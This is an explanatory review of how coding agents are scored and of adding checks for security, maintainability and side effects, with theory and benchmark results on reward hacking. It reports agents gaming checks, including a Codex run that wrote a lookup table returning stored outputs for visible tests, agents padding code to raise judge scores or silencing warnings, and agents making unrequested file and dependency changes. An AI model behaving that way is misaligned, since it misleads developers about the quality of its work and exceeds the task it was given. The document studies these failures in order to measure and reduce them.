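# Extending automated checks on coding agents to maintainability, security and side effects

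## How coding agents are scored, and which checks are being added

A coding agent is a language model with access to tools for reading, changing and running software. A developer gives it a task in ordinary words, such as a bug report, and gets back altered code. An ordinary program called the harness connects the model to the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a closing message or a request for a tool call, for instance to run a command. The harness carries out each call, appends the result to the text so far and queries the model again, until the model returns a closing message. That message may be only one line long. The agent's real product is the state in which it leaves the machine, which consists mostly of edited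 files but includes anything else the commands changed.

A check is any automated procedure that produces a verdict or a score from an agent's code or actions. The usual check is the project's test suite, a set of small programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

### From test suite to score and reward

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for scoring agents this way in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 12 popular Python projects and selected accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests before and after the human programmer's change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue text and the codebase and produces a patch, a list of edited lines.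 The grading program applies the patch and runs the tests that used to fail, along with others (a median of 51 per task) that check that existing behaviour still works. The task counts as resolved only if all the tests pass, and the benchmark score is the share of tasks resolved.

In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a single-author preprint that reviews 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, reports that by 1 September 2026 the leading system had reached 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the benchmark. When scores are that high, the tests are of little use for telling better code from worse.

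Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, also uses the same verdict. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which gives a reward of 1 if the final patch passes every hidden test and 0 otherwise.

When a model is trained with rewards, it makes several attempts at one task, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the average of the others. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. A passing attempt scores 1 while the other seven average 1/7, so it is about 0.86 above their average. A failing attempt scores 0 while the others average 2/7, so it is about 0.29 below. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in above-average attempts slightly more probable and the steps in below-average attempts slightly less probable.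 Over many tasks, these small adjustments add up to a lasting change in how the model writes code. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the task does not change the model.

Xu and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model on the all-or-nothing reward, which raised its first-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified from 26.00% to 34.63%. Training collapsed when the reward was the raw fraction of tests passed. Most tests in a repository already pass before the agent does anything, so an agent can get most of that reward by leaving the code alone. Xu and colleagues' own method gives more weight to the tests that fewer attempts pass, and it reached 38.30%. The model learns more from the tests this way, but the reward still gives no weight to qualities that no test covers.

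### An invoice endpoint that passes its tests

Suppose an agent has the task of adding an endpoint, an address at which a web service answers requests, that returns a customer's invoice. It writes this, in simplified Python:

```python
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    require_login()
    row = db.query("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", invoice_id)
    if row is None:
        return error(404)
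    return {"id": row.id, "total": cents_to_text(row.cents)}
```

One test logs in as a customer, requests that customer's own invoice and compares the total. Another requests an invoice number that does not exist and checks for an error. Both pass, as do all the older tests. The task counts as resolved on a benchmark, and the patch earns the full reward in training.

Yet any customer can read any other customer's invoices by changing the number in the request. The code checks that somebody has logged in but never compares that person with the invoice's owner. The case comes almost unchanged from MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the public, numbered catalogue of weakness types. MITRE's *About CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. In the catalogue's example, as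 here, the database query is safe against injected commands, and the fault is the missing ownership check.

The function `cents_to_text` is a second problem. The agent wrote it from scratch, although a helper called `format_money` in another file already does the same job. Anyone who later changes how the company prints amounts has to find both. This duplication reduces maintainability, which is how easily people can understand, change and extend code.

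The agent also upgraded an image library that the endpoint does not use. This is a side effect, meaning a change to files, systems or data that the task did not call for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, found changes to unrelated files in up to 21.50% of file-management cases. It also found unrequested changes to the environment, such as installing dependencies, in up to 53.00% of system-task cases. Scoring by the end result of the task did not detect any of these changes.

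A better test can catch the first defect by logging in as one customer, requesting another's invoice and expecting a refusal. But somebody has to think of that test beforehand, and often nobody does. Kadam cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which researchers' attacks succeeded against around half of the server programs that had passed their functional tests. The other two defects are harder to catch with tests, because neither changes any output that a test of the endpoint would compare. Passing the tests also doesn't establish that a project's maintainers would merge such a patch.

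### The five added checks

Static analysis is the oldest of the added checks and requires the fewest resources. A static analyzer searches code for defects without running it and reports each one as a finding. Some analyzers match simple patterns, such as an unused variable, while security analyzers trace data from a source, where user input enters the program, to a sink, such as a database query.

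Dynamic checks run the program. Fuzzing runs it on many generated inputs to provoke failures. It is often combined with a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program when an error such as an out-of-bounds memory access occurs. Exploit replay runs a known attack against new or repaired code to see whether the attack still works.

An ordinary test checks a single example, whereas property-based tests and formal verification start from a general rule. A property-based test takes a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, such as "no customer ever receives another customer's invoice", and checks it on generated inputs. For formal verification, someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and a program verifier tries to prove that the code meets it on every permitted input.

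A model-based judge is a language model that grades code, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Its verdicts can differ from run to run. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends calibrating such judges against human graders.

A before-and-after comparison records the system's files, installed packages and data when the agent starts and again when it stops, then lists the differences. Whoever sets up the comparison must also specify which differences the task permits.

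Applied to the invoice patch, the five would do roughly this:

| Check | Missing authorization | Duplicate helper | Unrelated upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Only with a rule written for this application's permissions | Yes, if the two functions are similar enough in form | Only with a rule about the dependency file, or if the new version has a known vulnerability |
| Dynamic checks | Exploit replay with a second customer's login: yes. Plain fuzzing: no, since nothing crashes | No | Only if the new version makes something fail |
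| Property-based tests, formal verification | Yes, if someone has stated the ownership rule | No | Only if the upgrade breaks a stated rule |
| Model-based judge | Possibly, more likely if it has the other endpoints for comparison | Possibly, if its input includes the file with the old helper | Likely, if its input includes the whole patch |
| Before-and-after comparison | No | No, since a new function in that file is a permitted change | Yes |

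The first cell is open to dispute because MITRE's own ratings differ. The catalogue entry with the invoice example rates automated static analysis as highly effective, although its text says only that such analysis can find some instances. *CWE-862*, MITRE's entry for missing authorization in general, rates it as limited. Analyzers have difficulty with custom permission schemes, and some functions are open to everyone by design, so a tool that reports every absent check will often be wrong. The lower rating is more believable here, because the entry with the higher rating describes tracing input from source to sink, and in the invoice code that trace ends in a correctly written query. MITRE is no more optimistic about automated dynamic analysis, which may find every interface that can be accessed without authorization, but a person still has to decide whether the business rules allow that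 access. Formal methods get a high rating, but they help only if the ownership rule is part of what is proved.

So most of the positive entries in the table depend on something a person has supplied: a rule, an attack, a specification, or a list of permitted changes. The judge needs the least preparation. It might catch all three defects without a rule written for any of them, whereas static analysis can find the missing authorization only with a rule made for this application. But a model that grows stronger can exploit a judge, according to *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). The paper compares ways of verifying agents' work by their cost at scale, how much of the user's intent they reflect, and how well they hold up while a model optimizes against them. In its comparison, tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover only a small part of the user's intent. Judges are also cheap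 and cover more of it. Expert human review covers intent and resists exploitation, but is too expensive at the scale of training.

Every check makes two kinds of error. A false negative is a real defect that the check does not report; the two invoice tests produce three. A false positive is a report of a defect where there is none. Tests produce these too. Kadam recounts OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The training literature sometimes reverses these terms. The Qwen Team uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that passes the tests, because "positive" there means a pass. In defect detection, the same result is a false negative.

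Developers usually combine checks. Anthropic gives the example of a task in which an agent must fix a login that accepts an empty password. The example uses tests, a rubric for code quality, three static analyzers and a check of the security log afterwards. Developers can combine the results into a weighted total or require the agent to pass every check. A gate is a check that the agent must pass before any other part of the score counts. Tests are the natural choice for a gate because, as Kadam observes, a program that does nothing is trivially secure. According to Anthropic, most evaluations of coding agents in practice use only unit tests and one rubric.

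### Four uses of a check, and the pressure each puts on it

How far anyone can trust a check depends on its error rates and also on what people do with the verdict.

The mildest use of an analyzer is to measure finished code. It runs once, after the agent has stopped, and the agent never receives the result, so the check can't influence the code. False negatives and false positives still distort the measurement.

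When checks are used as feedback, the harness passes the findings to the agent, which revises the code and tries again. If a finding says that an invoice endpoint lacks an authorization check, the agent may add code that compares the requester with the invoice's owner. Or it may add a call to a function that has "authorize" in its name but compares nothing, or a comment that turns the warning off. The finding may disappear in all three cases, though only the first change adds the missing check.

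In best-of-n selection, a program samples n complete solutions to one task and keeps the one that the check ranks highest. Even if the agent has no information about the check, the one kept out of sixteen invoice endpoints may be the most secure, or it may be the one whose defects the analyzer is worst at finding.

Checks exert the most pressure when used in training, because their results change the model's behavior on every later task. If the reward includes an analyzer's count of findings, the model becomes more likely to do whatever lowers that count, whether or not the code improves. The Qwen Team saw this when the reward came from judges that graded web pages by their source code and still screenshots. Models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not reward length in this way.

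The ranking of the four is rough. An agent that receives the exact text of a finding can target that finding more directly than selecting from four solutions can. Selection also becomes part of training when developers train a model on the selected solutions, as the Qwen Team did with the best of four web pages.

The pressure matters because each of these checks is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly. A count of findings stands in for security, and a rubric score stands in for maintainability. Reward hacking is raising the score without delivering the quality it was meant to measure. A drop in findings doesn't show whether the code became safer or only triggers fewer findings. Distinguishing the two requires a held-out measure, which is a measure of the same quality that wasn't used to train the agent, select it or give it feedback. For an agent trained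 against an analyzer, that could be a set of attacks run against the endpoints it writes, or a security engineer's review.

For every added check, we should therefore ask whether it improves the quality itself or only raises its own score. Much of the published work was not designed to detect what else changed when a score rose. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, only 70 measured any quality besides the one their technique was meant to improve. The count is approximate because a language model extracted the data, which Kadam then reviewed, but extraction errors could not explain such a large shortfall.

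## Theory: when an extra check helps and when it only moves the problem

Suppose an agent writes the invoice endpoint many times, and every version passes the tests. 75% of the versions have a flaw that a static analyzer flags, 20% have a flaw that it misses, and 5% are secure. The developers train the agent with a reward of 1 for unflagged code and 0 for flagged code. Assume that training multiplies the share of each kind of version by its reward and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The clean rate, the share of versions without findings, rises from 25% to 100%. The share of secure versions rises only from 5% to 20%, because they made up 5 of the 25 percentage points that received a reward. The other 80% still have a flaw that the analyzer misses.

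Best-of-n selection approaches the same limit. If the program selects an unflagged solution whenever it has sampled one, then with four samples 68% of the selected solutions are unflagged and 14% are secure. With sixteen samples, 99% are unflagged and 20% are secure.

The 20% figure holds only if training doesn't change the ratio of secure code to code with missed flaws, and real training may well change it. An agent that learned to repair every flagged flaw would reach 80% secure code, and one that learned to disguise those flaws would stay at 5%, though both would have a clean rate of 100%.

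### Adding a second check

Now suppose the developers reward only code that passes a second check as well. Assume for simplicity that neither check ever flags secure code.

| Second check | Flawed solutions that pass both checks, before training | Secure share after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Catches 90% of flaws, independently of the analyzer | 2% | 71% |
| Catches 90% of flaws, but the analyzer also misses all the others | 9.5% | 34% |
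| Misses exactly the flaws that the analyzer misses | 20% | 20% |

The check in the last row catches 79% of all flaws (75 out of 95) but adds nothing, because it catches none that the existing checks miss. The value of an extra check depends on how many of those missed flaws it catches, and its overall catch rate is a poor guide to that. Two analyzers that both trace data from source to sink probably miss many of the same flaws, while an analyzer and an exploit replay probably have fewer misses in common.

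A third independent check of the same quality would raise the end point to 96%. False positives lower the end point. If the independent second check also flagged 30% of secure solutions, the end point would be 64% instead of 71%.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

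In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for a large error, so the goal turns out lower than the proxy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. The effect is fairly mild, though, since in their model the goal still rises with the proxy, as it does in the move from 5% to 20%. The assumption of random error is doubtful for code because an analyzer misses the same pattern every time, so training can make that pattern more common.

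*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution of such errors determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal or harmful to it. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail of very large errors. Security may have such a tail, because one exposed database can do damage that thousands of secure endpoints don't make up for.

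The extremal variant occurs when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range where people observed it alongside the goal. In code written by people, short functions may go with readability. But an agent rewarded for short functions can cut a program into hundreds of one-line functions, and the old correlation is no evidence that anyone can read the result. This takes strong optimization, probably stronger than choosing the best of four ordinary patches.

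In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades without improving learning. Similarly, a comment can turn off an analyzer's warning without improving the code. The argument assumes that such a route is open, and developers can close this one by making the analyzer ignore those comments.

The adversarial variant involves another actor with different goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training a coding model on a check is similar because it rewards a high score. However, the model can learn to game the check without having a rival goal or knowing about it, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

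Manheim and Garrabrant analyze a single metric and note in a footnote that several metrics behave similarly. This fits the table above, since adding a check changes which errors remain, and optimization then acts on those errors.

### How rarely a proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is immune to all of this. They compare policies. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies A and B with

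J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B).

A proxy is hackable if some change that improves the proxy makes the true result worse. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much to the owner.

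Their main theorem covers all policies, including those that act partly at random. Over this full set, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. This is because a policy that does one thing half the time and another thing the other half earns the average of the two rewards.

In the invoice example, the analyzer is unhackable if a policy can only follow one of three fixed behaviors: always write secure code, always write the missed flaw, or always write the flagged flaw. It never ranks a worse one of these above a better one. This no longer holds once policies can mix the behaviors. A policy that writes secure code half the time and the flagged flaw the other half has a clean rate of 50%. The analyzer ranks it below a policy that always writes the missed flaw, which has a clean rate of 100% but is never secure.

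Language models choose their output partly at random, so the theorem applies to them more naturally than to a fixed program. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, because the same result holds for them. But Skalse and colleagues also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behavior. This second result applies to a developer choosing among five finished agents, although it doesn't identify which proxy to use.

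The weak point in applying this to code is the inference that training will lead an agent to make a bad move just because one exists. The definition counts any pair of policies, no matter how unlikely training is to reach them or how small the loss is. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later gave a weaker definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the starting policy. Going from 5% to 20% secure code would not count as hacking, even though most of the clean code is insecure. Guarantees are possible under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for the proxy that its method produces.

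### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Skalse and colleagues show that a loss is possible, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it is certain. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so past some point raising one means lowering another.

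In their example, the squares of four attributes may add up to at most 100. Suppose the attributes are four qualities of code: passing tests, freedom from findings, readability and absence of side effects. The person values the sum of the four, and none can fall below zero. Readability and absence of side effects start at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. The reward covers only tests and findings, so it rises throughout as the agent shifts resources toward them. The total first rises to 20, when all four qualities stand at 5, then falls back to 14.1, when tests and findings are at 7.1 each and the omitted qualities are at zero. If the reward had also covered readability, the total would have ended at 17.3.

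In the general theorem, the loss has no limit. The theorem assumes that the omitted attributes can fall far enough and that trade-offs between attributes eventually stop being worthwhile, typically because each attribute has diminishing returns. It also assumes that the agent optimizes all the way, which real training runs don't do.

For code, the assumption most likely to fail is that good qualities compete for a shared resource. Calling `format_money` takes less work than writing `cents_to_text`, and it leaves the code easier to maintain. An ownership check takes one line. When good qualities take this little effort, or help each other, a reward based on tests gives the agent no reason to sacrifice them, but no reason to supply them either. The assumption is more plausible when the agent has a tight limit on time or output, or when a quality needs real work, such as restructuring a module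 before adding to it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes restore the gains. The first is to require the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This result is the theoretical case for before-and-after comparisons, which work well for installed packages but poorly for new code, because a new function has no earlier maintainability to preserve. The second is to revise the proxy often enough, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. This guarantee holds only if the agent wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with the revisions.

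Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why an employer may pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. A worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends on the total attention given. Paying for the measurable task draws attention away from the others. MIT Sloan's account of a lecture by Holmstrom gives the example of teachers who are paid by test scores and spend too little time on creativity.

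Two parts of this argument apply poorly to code. First, a worker on a fixed wage still does some work, but a constant reward teaches a model nothing. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to train less on the measurable quality and rely more on habits from earlier training. Second, attention to one quality doesn't have to come at the expense of another. An agent that reads more of the codebase before editing may write code that is both more correct and less repetitive. The argument doesn't count against adding a check that measures a neglected task with reasonable accuracy.

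### Weighted sums and gates

Developers who have several checks must also decide how to combine them. In the example with the analyzer and the independent second check that catches 90% of flaws, 7% of solutions pass both checks before training, 25.5% pass exactly one, and 67.5% pass neither. If both checks are gates, only solutions that pass both earn a reward, and the proportional rule leads to 71% secure code after one round. With a weighted sum that gives half a point per check, the secure share is 25% after one round, 37% after two and 49% after three. With more rounds it approaches the same 71%, because only solutions that pass both checks get the top score.

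A gate wastes some training attempts, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores zero. With groups of eight, this happens 56% of the time under the double gate but only 4% of the time under the weighted sum.

Adding the check scores together and using the tests as a gate lead training to different end points when the model can't get the top score. Suppose passing the tests earns 0.7, a clean analyzer report earns 0.3, and the task is too hard for the model. Under the sum, an honest attempt that fails the tests and has one finding earns 0, while an empty patch earns 0.3. Training on such tasks would teach the agent to submit empty patches. If the analyzer score counts only when the tests pass, both patches earn 0 and that incentive disappears.

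This favors using the tests as a gate and a weighted sum for the remaining checks. The sum still lets the agent make up for a loss in one quality with a gain in another, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. More gates would prevent that, but a false positive in a gate takes away a good solution's entire reward, so a noisy check is a bad choice for a gate.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

All these difficulties arise because checks are imperfect, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that checks of a program's behavior cannot be made perfect. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

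The invoice service can illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether a program ever shows one customer another customer's invoice. Take any program P and write an endpoint that runs P, discarding its output, and then shows the wrong invoice. The endpoint leaks an invoice if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore decide for every program whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

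The theorem allows checkers that are sometimes wrong or sometimes give no answer. A sound checker never approves a program that violates the property, but it rejects some programs that satisfy it. Other tools report only violations they can demonstrate, and they miss some. A program verifier may stop without finding a proof.

This matters less for coding agents than it seems to, because a developer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. The team could require every invoice query to go through one function, `get_owned_invoice`, which compares the requester with the owner. Checking whether an endpoint follows that rule can be as simple as inspecting its text. If the function is correct and there is no other route to the data, code that follows the rule doesn't leak invoices. The checker will reject some safe endpoints that don't follow the rule, but the agent can rewrite them.

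Rice's theorem also does not apply to maintainability, because two programs can behave identically while one is far easier to change. It does not address whether the ownership rule was the right rule to check, either.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that a check should be scalable, faithful to the user's intent, and robust under optimization, but that no fixed check can meet all three demands for long. Users can't state their intent completely, so every check is a proxy, and training widens the gap between proxy and intent. The paper calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective" and concludes that developers must keep rebuilding their checks as models improve.

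The sources the paper cites support a weaker claim than "inevitable". The divergence that Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable is the regressional one, in which the goal can still improve. Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful move exists but explicitly decline to conclude that training will find it. Rice's theorem, which the paper mentions in a footnote as independent support, rules out a perfect checker for all programs but has no implications for what models learn. The Qwen Team's own training experiments, in which monitoring removed most of the hacking it could detect, also fit poorly with "inevitable".

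Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a better argument for inevitability, but it holds only if the qualities share a resource, the omitted ones can fall far, and optimization never stops. They also give better support for rebuilding checks, because in their model the proxy needs revision even if the agent never becomes more capable. Each improvement changes which quality is most worth improving next. But someone has to notice which quality has fallen behind, and that requires a measurement outside the reward.

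So the practical recommendation is sound, even though the claim of inevitability is too strong. Developers have to measure whether a check that worked for one model also works for a stronger one.

### Measuring the gap: SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of measurement, with 30 tasks that range from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written description and visible tests that each cover one feature. Held-out tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The description already requires such combinations, and every task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the held-out tests.

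The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy around it. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More optimization didn't reliably help. In an earlier study of GPU code, the same team compared how often a piece of code got faster in isolation with how often it made a full program faster. The difference grew from 26.4 points after 10 optimization steps to 57.8 points after 100.

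The most extreme case came from the task of writing a C compiler. One run of Codex produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, the agent wrote a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table because it ranked candidates by their visible score.

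Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often the agent had written each feature separately, and the features failed when a query combined them. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The gap between the two scores is better read as the amount by which the visible score overstates how well the program works. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but combined tests are also harder, and an agent of limited skill would fail many of them without gaming the visible tests. A small gap doesn't prove quality, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

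Zhao and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They suggest that more tests help an agent that has the skill but lacked the feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

A different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, had a gap of only 14.5 points. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. In nearly all its failures, it compiled an invalid program, such as one that declares the same variable twice, without reporting an error. Its developers had tested it on more than 900 C programs, but that suite checks only whether correct programs produce correct output.

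## Maintainer review as a yardstick for code that passes its tests

SpecBench's held-out tests can show that features fail in combination, but they don't detect a duplicated helper or an unrelated upgrade. A project's maintainers often notice these problems when they read a proposed change and decide whether to merge it, or make it part of the project. In that one decision, they weigh correctness, readability and scope.

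In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests.

### METR's study

Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from agents built on five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and estimated the patch's progress toward a version they could merge.

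METR did not tell the maintainers where a patch came from. They may still have guessed, since agents have recognizable habits and the human patches were already part of the projects.

As a baseline, METR mixed in 47 of those human patches, all of which the projects had merged months or years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The benchmark's pass rate needs no such correction because every human patch passes the tests.

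After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for noise in their decisions, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Claude 4.5 Sonnet completes successfully half the time. This was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by maintainers, although both figures involve extrapolation.

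The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the pytest figure could reflect a strict project or a strict reviewer. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the agents' scores were still around half their test scores.

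Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the patches were good, instead of 50%, and the real gap would be wider. The adjusted gap could also be too wide, because maintainers may have accepted some old human patches because they recognized them, which would make the baseline too high. The gap is large enough that neither problem is likely to remove it.

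### Why maintainers refused patches

Maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. They rejected others because the patch broke something elsewhere or didn't fix the issue. Patches that passed without fixing the issue reveal a flaw in the tests, which are supposed to verify the fix.

Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. Claude 4 Opus hardly raised the acceptance rate, but many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

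The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems and does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, the service that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. They ignored missing tests at METR's request, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the 24 points may not hold for the much stronger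 models of late 2026.

### How FrontierCode turns review into checks

For FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition released in June 2026, maintainers write down their standards once in a form that a program can apply to any number of patches, so people don't have to review each one. Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents because it sells one, Devin.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to infer the rest from the code. For each task, the maintainer divides a list of criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it, and a patch that fails one scores zero.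 Otherwise, the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets.

Ordinary tests and build commands cover much of the correctness. The other methods are easier to judge with the invoice patch in mind:

- Scope limits restrict which files a patch may change and how many lines, and a model can also judge whether a change stays inside one function. A file limit would catch the unrelated upgrade of the image library.
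- The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the broken code can't have detected the bug. This works less well for new features. Any test of the invoice endpoint fails on the old code, because the endpoint doesn't exist there, and that includes a test that never tries a second customer's login.
- Adapted tests deal with valid solutions that use different function names or error messages from the ones the tests expect. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests, or the application code, until the names match. Fewer good patches fail for superficial reasons this way, but a careless edit could also repair the defect that the test was there to find.
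- For readability and design, a language model grades the patch against a written instruction. An instruction to reuse existing formatting helpers could catch `cents_to_text`, subject to the errors that such judges make.

### The LOG_WARNING task

One task comes from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the text to standard error, the output channel for error messages. It must then use the function for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function. In simplified form:

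```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, because `std::cerr` is standard error, so no test of the program's current output could distinguish them. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the second version would write the first line of each warning to the file and still print the rest on the screen. That person would have to find and fix every long warning in the project.

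The criterion is a blocker, so this patch scores zero regardless of what else it gets right. The patch does make the code harder to maintain, but zero is a harsh score for that. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the contributor would fix the problem within minutes.

### Looking for ways to cheat the rubric

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to get a passing score with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. Devin looks for more ways to do this. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric rejects it. Four more solutions of different quality test whether the scores spread out as intended. Finally, a Cognition researcher reviews every task.

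Lu and colleagues credit this process with an 81% reduction in grading errors, but they describe the figure in two ways. In one place, it covers only wrong solutions that a benchmark accepts, and the comparison is with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Elsewhere, it also covers wrongly rejected solutions, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". Cognition keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check the claim.

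### FrontierCode scores by version

The launch version had three nested subsets. Diamond held the 50 hardest tasks, Main the 100 hardest and Extended all 150. Version 1.1 reports only Main and Extended, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. It also gives a score of zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, such as looking up a source that contains the solution. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced a new set of tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers and larger changes.

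| Version and subset | Highest-scoring model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, Diamond | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| Launch, Main | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| Launch, Extended | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
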